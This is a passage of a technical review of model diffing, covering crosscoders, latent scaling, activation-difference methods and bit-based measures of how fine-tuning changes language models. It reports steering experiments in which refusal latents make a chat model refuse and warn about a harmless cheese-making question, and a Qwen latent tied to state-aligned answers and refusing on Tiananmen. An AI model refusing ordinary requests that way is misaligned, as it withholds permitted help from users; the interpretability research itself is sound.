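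An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained for. It identified the general subject in 91 per cent of cases when it had these readings and could ask the models five questions, compared with 39 per cent when it had 50 questions but no readings.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, the model can lower its loss by always representing cake. To test this, they replaced the tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the original model's. All three models they tested then predicted the training data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. When they mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the narrow training data, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject, but some models also learned the false facts less well.

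Ordinary chat tuning left few or no traces of this kind. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly tuned models may be poor stand-ins for chat models in research. Chat tuning may still change the activations just as much, because averaging over thousands of texts keeps only the constant part of the change. If tuning shifts an activation by +1 along some direction in half of the texts and by −1 in the other half, the average difference is zero although every text was affected. A model that learns to respond differently to different requests should produce many shifts that depend on context, which this method can barely detect.

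### The same representations, used differently

Models with the same internal components may use them at different times. Du and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", units in the last feed-forward layer that make a prediction more or less certain without changing how the tokens rank, much as temperature does. They used the weights to pick ten in each model. In each of five pairs, the base and tuned models shared eight to ten of these neurons, with very similar weights, so Du and colleagues conclude that the neurons can't explain why tuned models differ in confidence. But a neuron with unchanged weights can still respond more strongly if earlier layers send it a different input. Ruling the neurons out would require comparing how active they are in both models on the same text.

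Experiments that steer a base model show the role of timing in reasoning. According to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), reasoning models write long solutions in which they express uncertainty, test examples and return to earlier steps, whereas ordinary models tend to proceed linearly. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the base model writes every token. A sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations indicates which kind of reasoning step is due, and a vector added to the base model's activations induces that step.

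For models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrid closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base and reasoning models, averaged over three mathematics tests. If a base model solved 40 per cent of the problems and the reasoning model 80, the hybrid would solve about 70. The paper concludes that the base model could already carry out the reasoning steps and that reinforcement learning mainly changed when the model uses them. This result agrees with the token-swapping experiments and has the same limitation, because the trained model still chooses which step to use.

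Steering was not enough for models that had learned from another model's written solutions, with or without reinforcement learning afterwards. The paper takes this as a sign that such training creates or substantially refines reasoning mechanisms. The steering vectors may instead have been too crude for these models. Still, the contrast fits the measurements of tokens and weights, where SFT on text from other sources usually changed more than reinforcement learning did.

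## Comparing features with crosscoders

A dictionary trained on the base model has no entry for a concept that only the chat model uses. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once, so an entry, called a latent, can have a strong direction in one model and none in the other. In principle, researchers can use this to list the concepts that tuning added. The first lists contained thousands of latents, but in the case researchers have checked most closely, about two thirds were artefacts of the training method.

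### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at the same layer and token. From the two vectors it computes a single strength for each latent j,

f_j = max(0, e_base,j · h_base + e_chat,j · h_chat + c_j),

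where the vectors e and the number c_j are learned in training. It then rebuilds each activation from that strength and the model's own directions:

ĥ_base = b_base + Σ f_j · d_base,j

ĥ_chat = b_chat + Σ f_j · d_chat,j.

Like an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a crosscoder should use only a few latents for any token. Training therefore minimizes

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ Σ f_j (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖).

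The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty. It is an L1 penalty, meaning it grows in proportion to the size of what it penalizes. The researcher chooses its weight, μ.

Lindsey and colleagues deliberately added the two norms in the penalty. If a latent's direction has a norm of 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the sum is 2.1, and removing the base direction lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the norm of both directions joined into one vector, it would be √(2.0² + 0.1²), or about 2.0025, and the same removal would lower it by only 0.0025. The sum therefore pushes small directions toward zero much more strongly, which makes latents that belong to one model easier to recognize.

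To sort the latents, researchers compare the two norms:

Δ_norm = ½ · [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

In the example this gives ½ · (1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975. The value is 0.5 when the two norms are equal, 1 when the latent has no base direction, and 0 when it has no chat direction. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only at 0.9 or above, base-only at 0.1 or below, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6, so the latent in the example is chat-only. A chat-only latent can still have a base direction with up to a fifth of the norm of its chat direction.

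### The first results

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, together about 1 per cent of the dictionary, and the two models shared almost all the rest. Some of the latents specific to the base model represented human-assistant conversations of a kind that Claude's training discourages.

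For almost all the shared latents, the two models' directions were closely aligned, which suggests that the concept means the same in both models. For a few thousand, the alignment was very low or even negative, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. If so, tuning changed about as many shared concepts as it added or removed, and counting only model-specific latents misses the changed ones.

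The researchers presented all this as preliminary and said they had picked their examples by hand. They couldn't readily interpret most of the latents specific to one model.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that in smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, latents specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They suggest this happens because latents compete for limited space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. If the dictionary is too small for all the concepts, a latent that serves only one model has to cover several of them to provide enough benefit to be included.

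They tested this on artificial activations with a known set of concepts. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the model-specific latents were active more often than the shared ones, as in the real models. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. Real models probably contain far more concepts than any existing dictionary can hold, so counting model-specific latents is a poor way to estimate the number of model-specific concepts.

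Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, forced them to have the same direction in both models, and reduced their sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual value. These latents absorbed much of what the models had in common. After this change, most of the model-specific latents represented a single concept. When the researchers compared a base model with its tuned version, these concepts concerned chatbot behaviour and tool use.

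### Two ways to mistake a shared concept for a new one

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on the openly available Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using layer 13 of 26. Their dictionary had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. With the original L1 penalty, 3,176 latents (4.3 per cent) were chat-only. They identified two ways the penalty can cause a latent to be classed as chat-only even though the base model also has the concept.

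They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has a strength of 1 on some token, and the concept adds a vector of length 2.0 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.6 to the base model's. Accurate directions would give a norm difference of 0.85, too low for a chat-only latent. Now let μ be 1.2. If the crosscoder gives the base direction a norm of n, this part of the loss is (0.6 − n)² + 1.2n, which is smallest at n = 0. For the chat direction, it is (2.0 − n)² + 1.2n, which is smallest at n = 1.4. The best solution therefore has no base direction, so the norm difference is 1, and the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

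In the other error, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with two latents, one for each model. Suppose the concept has a direction of norm 1 in both models and a strength of 3. Leaving out the factor μ, one shared latent adds 3 · (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together add 3 · (0 + 1) + 3 · (1 + 0) = 6. The reconstructions are also identical, so both options have the same loss, although the shared latent is the better description.

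Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in their own crosscoder. In 109 cases, the chat direction of a chat-only latent and the base direction of a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

### Latent scaling

To find the misclassified latents, Minder and colleagues asked how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model's activations. For many tokens x_i, they computed the factor β that makes the latent's contribution fit those activations best:

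β_base = the value of β that minimizes Σ ‖β · f_j(x_i) · d_chat,j − h_base(x_i)‖².

The solution is a simple formula,

β_base = Σ f_j(x_i) · (h_base(x_i) · d_chat,j) / (‖d_chat,j‖² · Σ f_j(x_i)²).

They computed β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and took the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the direction is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it to the same degree.

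For example, suppose a latent has a direction of norm 1 and activates with strength 1 on 100 tokens. If the concept adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation on all 100 tokens, β_chat is 2. If it adds a vector of the same length to the base model's activation on 30 of them, β_base is 0.6 and the ratio is 0.3. The ratio is also 0.3 if the concept adds a vector of length 0.6 to the base model's activation on all 100 tokens. Latent scaling therefore can't distinguish a concept that the base model uses less often from one that it represents more weakly.

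The same calculation can identify which error occurred. The missing information is in the base model's reconstruction error after complete shrinkage, but in the reconstruction itself after latent decoupling, because other latents supply it. Minder and colleagues computed one ratio from the errors and another from the reconstructions, and accepted a chat-only latent as genuine if the error ratio was below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. For the comparison of several model pairs below, they counted a latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6. By this criterion, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents in Gemma were false.

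### Limiting the number of active latents

The researchers then trained a second crosscoder without a penalty on the norms. They used BatchTopK, an existing method for ordinary sparse autoencoders. It processes a batch of tokens together, ranks all latents on all tokens by f_j · (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖), keeps the highest, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero.

This removes the cause of complete shrinkage, because a small base direction adds no penalty once its latent is among those kept. It also discourages decoupling, because on a token where both models use a concept, two separate latents take up two of the limited places, while one shared latent takes up only one.

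| Type of latent in Gemma 2 2B | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 (4.3%) | 134 (0.2%) |
| Base-only | 1,437 (1.9%) | 5 (under 0.01%) |
| Shared | 53,569 (72.7%) | 62,373 (84.6%) |

The remaining latents fall between these groups. Only one of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder was false. Yet by the stricter test, this crosscoder also had more chat-specific latents than the L1 crosscoder. It had 301 with both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder, and 979 with both below 0.4, compared with 201. Even for this one crosscoder, the share of the dictionary that tuning added is therefore 0.2, 0.4 or 1.3 per cent, depending on the criterion.

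Minder and colleagues found the same contrast in other pairs of models. The first three rows of the table compare a base model with its chat version, and the last two compare an already tuned model with the same model after further training.

| Models | L1: specific to tuned model | Of these, false | BatchTopK: specific to tuned model | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
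| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, tuned on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, after further RL | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The last row seems to conflict with the comparison of weights. Zhu and colleagues found that ProRL, the reinforcement learning method in that row, changed most of the weights, but the crosscoder had no latent specific to the tuned model. The training may mainly have changed how the model uses existing concepts, but the crosscoder may also have missed new ones.

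BatchTopK makes such misses more likely because it favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When the researchers selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of chat-only latents that passed the test did not increase.

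### Turning base activations into chat activations

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting its answers. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation in the middle layer, added the chat model's contribution from a chosen set S of latents,

h_S = h_base + Σ f_j · d_chat,j (summed over the latents in S),

and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then computed the KL divergence between the predictions of this hybrid and those of the ordinary chat model. The starting point for comparison was the hybrid without any added latents. The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model.

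In one version, they replaced the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation. This cut the divergence by 59 per cent over full answers and by 78 per cent over the first nine tokens they measured. They did not measure the first token of each answer. The two crosscoders gave almost identical results, so although BatchTopK sorted the latents better, it did not capture more of the difference between the models.

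To test the sorting, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest norm difference in the BatchTopK crosscoder, matching the number of chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder. Adding the upper half of these, about 2 per cent of the dictionary, cut the early divergence by 50 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the lower half. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher norm differences did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a group that did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK latents.

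These cuts make the correction look larger than it is. For small differences, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference, so halving the difference in every direction cuts the divergence by about 75 per cent. A 59 per cent cut corresponds to correcting about a third of the difference, and a 78 per cent cut to correcting about half.

The researchers also tested the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. They kept the reconstruction of the base activation and added the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full answers, this reduced the divergence slightly more than exchanging the reconstructions did. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the other 12 per cent held at least as much of the difference in behaviour as everything the dictionary described. On the early tokens, the error was less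 than half as useful as the latents, so the crosscoder describes the start of an answer much better than the rest.

The test has two further limits. As with other transplants between models, the parts may not fit together well, and some of the measured improvement could come from repairing this mismatch. The encoder also takes both models' activations as input, so the latents' strengths depend partly on the chat model. The experiment shows that a small set of directions carries much of the early difference, but the chat model is still needed to determine when to use them.

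### The markers between turns

Chat models receive a conversation in a fixed template, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. About 40 per cent of the 134 chat-only latents are active mainly on these template tokens.

Minder and colleagues tested the importance of the template tokens with another hybrid, which used the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This hybrid came as close to the chat model as the one with the top half of the selected latents, or slightly closer, both over full answers and on the early tokens. A few tokens that carry no content therefore account for much of the difference between the two models, but not all of it.

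This is similar to Laubrock's finding that the change in his models' judgments reached the answer through the tokens of the question that followed the text. A marker at the end of the user's turn is a convenient place to collect what the model has computed about the request. But a base model's pretraining data probably contained very few such markers, so some of these latents may only reflect that the chat model recognizes the format.

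The format of the test data can affect the number of chat-only latents. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, by Connor Kissane and colleagues, describes an earlier crosscoder trained on the same Gemma models. They used "User:" and "Assistant:" instead of the official template, which often made the base model fail. Of their 16,384 latents, 265 (1.6 per cent) were chat-only, compared with 4.3 per cent in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, who suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may both explain the lower number.

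### What the chat-only latents respond to

Minder and colleagues describe fifteen of the 134 chat-only latents in detail. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences and feelings. Its activation reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Others are active when the user makes a false claim, leaves out necessary information, tells a joke, or asks for a summary or a rewrite. Another measures how long an answer the user wants.

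Several latents related to refusals activate on different triggers. One was active for a request to build a bomb but not for a hostile remark about French people, and another was active for the remark but not the request. A third was active for both and for a sensitive question about sex. A fourth activates once the model has refused.

The researchers added some of these directions to the chat model's activations while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful requests, the model refused to provide instructions and mentioned safety. With the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, it warned against harmful generalizations about people. In both cases it then discussed how cheese is made. The latents can start a refusal, but the rest of the network partly counteracts them.

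Most of these examples concern how to handle a request rather than knowledge about the world, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. Still, deciding whether a user's claim is false or a request is dangerous requires more than choosing a format. The fifteen examples are also only a selection, and specialist knowledge acquired in tuning might rarely appear in the web text and conversations used to train the crosscoder.

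### Looking for the differences directly

An ordinary crosscoder uses most of its capacity on what the models share. *SAE on activation differences* describes an alternative that trains a sparse autoencoder on h_chat − h_base alone. A concept that contributes 3d to both activations cancels out, while one that contributes 3d in the base model and 5d in the chat model leaves 2d. *SAE on activation differences* reports latents that capture specific changes in behaviour between base and chat models, but calls the findings preliminary. The method also avoids dividing latents into shared and exclusive ones, a distinction that is often unclear in practice.

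Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, kept both reconstructions and added a term for the difference:

‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f_j · (d_tuned,j − d_base,j)‖².

Apart from constants, the new term is the squared difference between the two reconstruction errors. If both errors are (1, 0), the usual loss is 1 + 1 = 2 but the new term is zero. If they are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the usual loss is still 2 but the new term is 4. Training therefore favors describing what differs between the models over what they have in common. Kassem and colleagues also reserved a fifth of the dictionary for shared latents and excluded those from the new term, so that they could not capture the differences.

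The team tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten narrowly tuned models, of the same kinds as those that had shown readable traces of their tuning on unrelated text. For each model, they examined the three latents with the most extreme norms. A test succeeded if adding or subtracting a latent changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated that latent most strongly matched the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the method with designated shared latents succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five; the paper lists five successes for one version but reports a total of four.

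As a control, Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a Llama chat model. For each latent, they measured one model's norm as a share of the two models' combined norm, which is 0.5 when the norms are equal. All the latents meant to capture differences lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences. But they did not compare a base model with a chat model.

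### Comparing models without a common base

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divided the dictionary in advance. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has some latents that can describe only the first model, some that can describe only the second, and others that are shared. In a simulation with two artificial models and 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did. It usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive, which the researchers consider acceptable when the aim is to find safety problems.

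They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, chat models from different companies, with 5 per cent of the dictionary reserved for exclusive latents. One Qwen latent controlled agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Without intervention, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent produced something close to propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. A Llama latent controlled claims of American superiority. The Qwen latent appeared in all five training runs and the Llama latent in four. But most exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

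Because the researcher fixes the size of each part, this design can't measure how much two models differ. It would reserve the same number of exclusive places in the dictionary even if the models were identical. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report difficulties in early trials with base models and their tuned versions, where similar latents appeared on both sides.

Their ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama and Qwen provides a comparison that the studies of base and chat models lack. Among the 500 latents most specific to Qwen, the Llama direction's median share of the sum of the two norms was 0.1726. Minder and colleagues count a latent as exclusive if one norm is at most a fifth of the other, which corresponds to a share of at most 0.1667. Fewer than 250 latents can therefore have met that limit on the Qwen side, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the dictionary if this crosscoder had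 131,072 latents, like the divided one.

This is about the same as the 0.2 per cent of chat-only latents in Gemma, although Llama and Qwen don't share a base model. The comparison is rough, because more than 250 latents met the limit on the Llama side and the two crosscoders differ in size and in the number of active latents. But it suggests that a very small share of exclusive latents is weak evidence that tuning changed little, because BatchTopK crosscoders produce few exclusive latents even for models with separate origins.

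### A new concept or an old one in a new place

Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that the model learned in tuning from an older one that tuning made active in different contexts. None of these variants removes this limit.

Suppose a base model represents embarrassment along a direction d when processing novels, and tuning makes the chat model represent it along the same direction when a user points out the model's mistakes. In those conversations, d is present in the chat model's activations and absent from the base model's. The crosscoder can describe this with a latent that has a chat direction but no base direction. Its norm difference is 1, and latent scaling gives a ratio of 0 because d is absent from the base model's activations on the tokens where the latent is active. The latent therefore passes both tests for being chat-only, even though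 the base model already represents embarrassment along d in other text.

There are signs that this happens. In about 60 per cent of the 109 closely matched pairs in the L1 crosscoder, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. The two models apparently represented the same concept but used it in different places. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues created artificial activations in which both models shared a set of concepts but often used them at different times. Their crosscoder classified concepts as exclusive to one model when they rarely occurred in both models together.

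The latent for false claims may be a real example. Du and colleagues found that a direction separating true from false statements in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B also works in its chat version. If Gemma is similar, its base model already has much of the information that this chat-only latent depends on, and tuning may have added only the response to a user who makes a false claim.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent whose norm difference was below 0.6, so the chat-only directions are not copies of shared or base-only ones in the dictionary. But the base model could still represent the same concept as a combination of several directions, or along one that the crosscoder didn't learn.

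Adding a latent's direction to the base model doesn't settle the question either. Kassem and colleagues did this with a model trained on false facts about baking. The base model normally denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed after they added the direction. For models trained on harmful advice, they interpret the same kind of result as evidence that a capability was already present but inactive. But the baking claim was invented, and the tuned model learned it from its training documents, so a direction's effect on the base model can't show that what it adds was there before tuning.

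A dictionary trained on the base model alone would help with part of the problem. Lindsey and colleagues point out that applying one to the tuned model can reveal which of the base model's concepts become active in new contexts. If a chat-only direction matches a latent in the dictionary, the concept is probably old. If it matches none, the concept may be new, or the dictionary may be too small to contain it.

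## Measuring adaptation in bits

Counts of changed tokens, weights and latents are on different scales. Vergara-Browne and colleagues first tried to track how the features in sparse autoencoders change during tuning. They gave up after some months because even autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint learned very different features. They then asked how many bits it takes to get a certain score out of a model, a question that applies equally to prompts, training data and adapters.

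### The shortest program that reaches a score

In their definition, a task consists of a distribution of inputs and a function that scores the answers. The complexity of a task T at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. If the program can also read a model's weights θ, and the weights don't count towards its length, this becomes the conditional task complexity,

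C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ },

where P_θ is the program P with access to θ.

A program that solves 90 per cent of school mathematics problems from scratch would have to interpret English, plan a solution and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. With access to a good language model, the program may only have to load the model and pass it the problem. The difference between the two lengths, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task.

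The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that, for many useful and complex tasks, a short program is enough to get a high score from a pretrained model. This version is no longer about style or format.

### How prompts, examples and adapters become programs

The programs in the experiments are Python scripts with attached data. Standard libraries for running language models don't count towards the length.

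Arithmetic coding compresses the data using the model's predictions. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.001 takes about 10. The researchers calculated these code lengths without running the compression.

A prompt becomes a program that stores the compressed prompt, unpacks it and places it before each request. For training examples, the model compresses each batch just before training on it, so later batches take fewer bits as the model learns. The program unpacks the first batch, trains the model on it, uses the updated model to unpack the next batch, and so on until it has rebuilt the tuned model. For an adapter such as LoRA, the program stores the trained weights, usually at 16 bits each.

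Adapters take up many more bits than the scripts that run a model. Even a rank-1 adapter for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers and takes up 131,072 bits. The script for running a model with a prompt takes up 3,704 bits, and the one without a prompt takes up 2,952.

### Results for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, mostly using checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, before the midtraining that includes instruction data. They measured performance on school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow rules such as "do not use commas". For each task they tried many programs and kept those that no other program beat on both length and score.

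Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent. The shortest programs were mostly prompts. If this one was also a prompt, the compressed text took up only about 650 bits and the script took up most of the program. As with the 13-parameter adapter, the methods for solving the problems must already be in the model's weights. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

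Further gains required much longer programs. With a program of about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K. This was 6 points higher than with the first program, but the program was about 275 times as long. On IFEval, all three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

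The team also compared pretrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models. Pretrained Olmo 3 7B reached its best GSM8K score, 67.6 per cent, with 5 million bits, and its best IFEval score, 68.5 per cent, with 25 million. For the post-trained models, increasing program length beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent on IFEval.

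This doesn't mean that post-training only made old abilities easier to reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models' post-training data included training data for both tests, so the weights may already contain what a program would otherwise have to supply. The pretrained checkpoints also seem to predate midtraining, which they put at 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3, so some of the improvement may come from that stage. They also plotted the curves for translation and for a set of logic problems with explanations, but did not discuss the results.

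Pretrained SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its best GSM8K score, roughly the size of a full copy of its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. This figure probably greatly overstates what the task requires, because a much smaller program containing the training data could rebuild the same weights. None of the programs of this kind that the researchers tested matched the score, possibly because they didn't try the lowest learning rate used for full fine-tuning.

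### How much information a weight difference holds

The same reasoning limits how much information a weight difference can contain. BitDelta stores about one bit per weight, or about 3 billion bits for a model with 3 billion weights. The largest fine-tuning dataset in these experiments, about 395,000 mathematics examples, compresses to about 30 million bits with SmolLM3. Anyone with the base model can rebuild the weight difference from these 30 million bits and a short script that repeats the exact training procedure. The information in the difference is therefore at most a hundredth of the size of its one-bit version, even if every weight has changed.

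Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that one-bit compression makes fine-tuning look more informative than it is. That holds for tuning on one task, but not necessarily for a finished chat model. They estimate that SmolLM3's post-training data contain 37.5 billion unique tokens, so the data take up more than 3 billion bits if the average token takes more than 0.08 bits. In the dictionary experiment described earlier, Mistral's instruct version needed about 0.23 bits per token even for its own replies. For a complete chat model, the signs of the weight difference may well be a shorter description than the data.

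Not everything in the training data ends up as useful information in the weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the part that the model can't put to use. Suppose Alice has a set of questions with answers and Bob has only the questions. Both start with the same model. Alice sends each answer in compressed form, and both then train on it before she sends the next. The excess description length is

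EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

The sum is the total number of bits needed to send the n answers, with each answer yᵢ encoded using the model as it was before training on that answer. L_test(θ*) is the average number of bits needed to send a new answer using the final model. If 1,000 answers take 4,000 bits to send and the final model still needs 3 bits for each new one, the excess is 1,000 bits. If each answer is a random coin flip, sending all 1,000 takes 1,000 bits, but each new one still takes one bit after training, so the excess is about zero. A program that stores the training data would need all 1,000 bits to store the coin flips.

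Donoway and colleagues developed this measure to distinguish training that brings out a latent ability from training that teaches a new one. Their paper supports it with proofs and simplified models, and leaves the measurements on language models to a companion paper. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) also uses one scale for fine-tuning and for examples given in a prompt, and separates the bits a model stores from those it uses.

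In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed trained LoRA adapters to find the smallest size, in bits, that kept 90 per cent of the improvement in loss on unseen text. That size rose with the amount of distinct training data, even when the amount of computation stayed the same. But when they used the same three datasets on seven base models, the sizes differed substantially between models, and so did the order of the datasets by size. The number of bits therefore depends on what the base model can already do as well as on the data.

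They also showed that some of the stored information can be harmful. They trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with correct final answers but worked solutions from other problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from the untuned model's 77.6 per cent to 23.7 per cent. When they compressed the adapter heavily, accuracy rose to 82.9 per cent.

### More data keeps improving performance

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to mean that a small number of examples should be enough for a model to reach its best performance. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. The training sets ranged from 100 examples to between 2,700 and 15,000, depending on the task. Performance P rose with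 the number of examples D roughly as

P = a · D^(1/b).

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The curve gives scores of about 35 per cent after 100 examples, 48 after 1,000 and 62 after all 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by about 1.09, compared with only 1.03 in programming, where b was 23.43. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it predicts a perfect GSM8K score at about 280,000 examples, but performance had clearly not levelled off after 1,000.

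They also compared Llama 3 8B models tuned on 1,000 general examples from LIMA with models tuned on 1,000 examples of the task itself. The table gives accuracy and how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers, in per cent.

| Training data | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, preferred | Multi-step questions, accuracy | Multi-step questions, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 14.7 | 84.4 | 21 | 20 |
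| Examples of the task | 46.5 | 0.24 | 36 | 57 |

In mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the model that was wrong more often, apparently because that model answered like a chatbot. This weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, because the LIMA experiment relied on preferences between answers.

GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of error, to separate style from reasoning. Format errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The total number of mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 in mathematics) than with format errors (0.93). That gap is weak evidence because it is small and based on only four training levels. But format errors levelled off early, which is good evidence that later gains came from something else.

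Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning can add knowledge. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the model's pretraining data ended. They then trained two models on those events, the Llama 3 8B base model and a version of it already tuned to reason in several steps.

| Model | Direct questions, before | Direct questions, after | Two-step questions, before | Two-step questions, after |
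|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 65% | 12% | 37% |
| Tuned for reasoning | 32% | 81% | 27% | 55% |

They conclude that the tuned model learned new facts better, but it scored higher both before and after training on the events. On direct questions, training added 57 points to the base model's score and 49 to the tuned model's. On two-step questions, it added 25 points for the base model and 28 for the tuned model. When the events were in the prompt instead, the tuned model gained much more than the base model. Prior tuning therefore seems to have helped mainly with using facts already available. Still, both models learned facts missing from pretraining, so fine-tuning can add knowledge. Whether ordinary chat tuning adds much is a separate question, and the study covers only SFT.

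### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial by where in the model the change takes place. A model's last step multiplies the final activation h by an output matrix W to get a logit for every token. They froze the base model and trained only a correction ΔW to this matrix, so that the logits became (W + ΔW)h, minimizing the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions. The corrected model can choose different words, but for a given text it computes the same activations as the base model.

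| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, new output layer | GSM8K, chat | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, new output layer | TruthfulQA, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| Llama-2-13b | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 22.4 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 33 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 40 | 65 | 74 |

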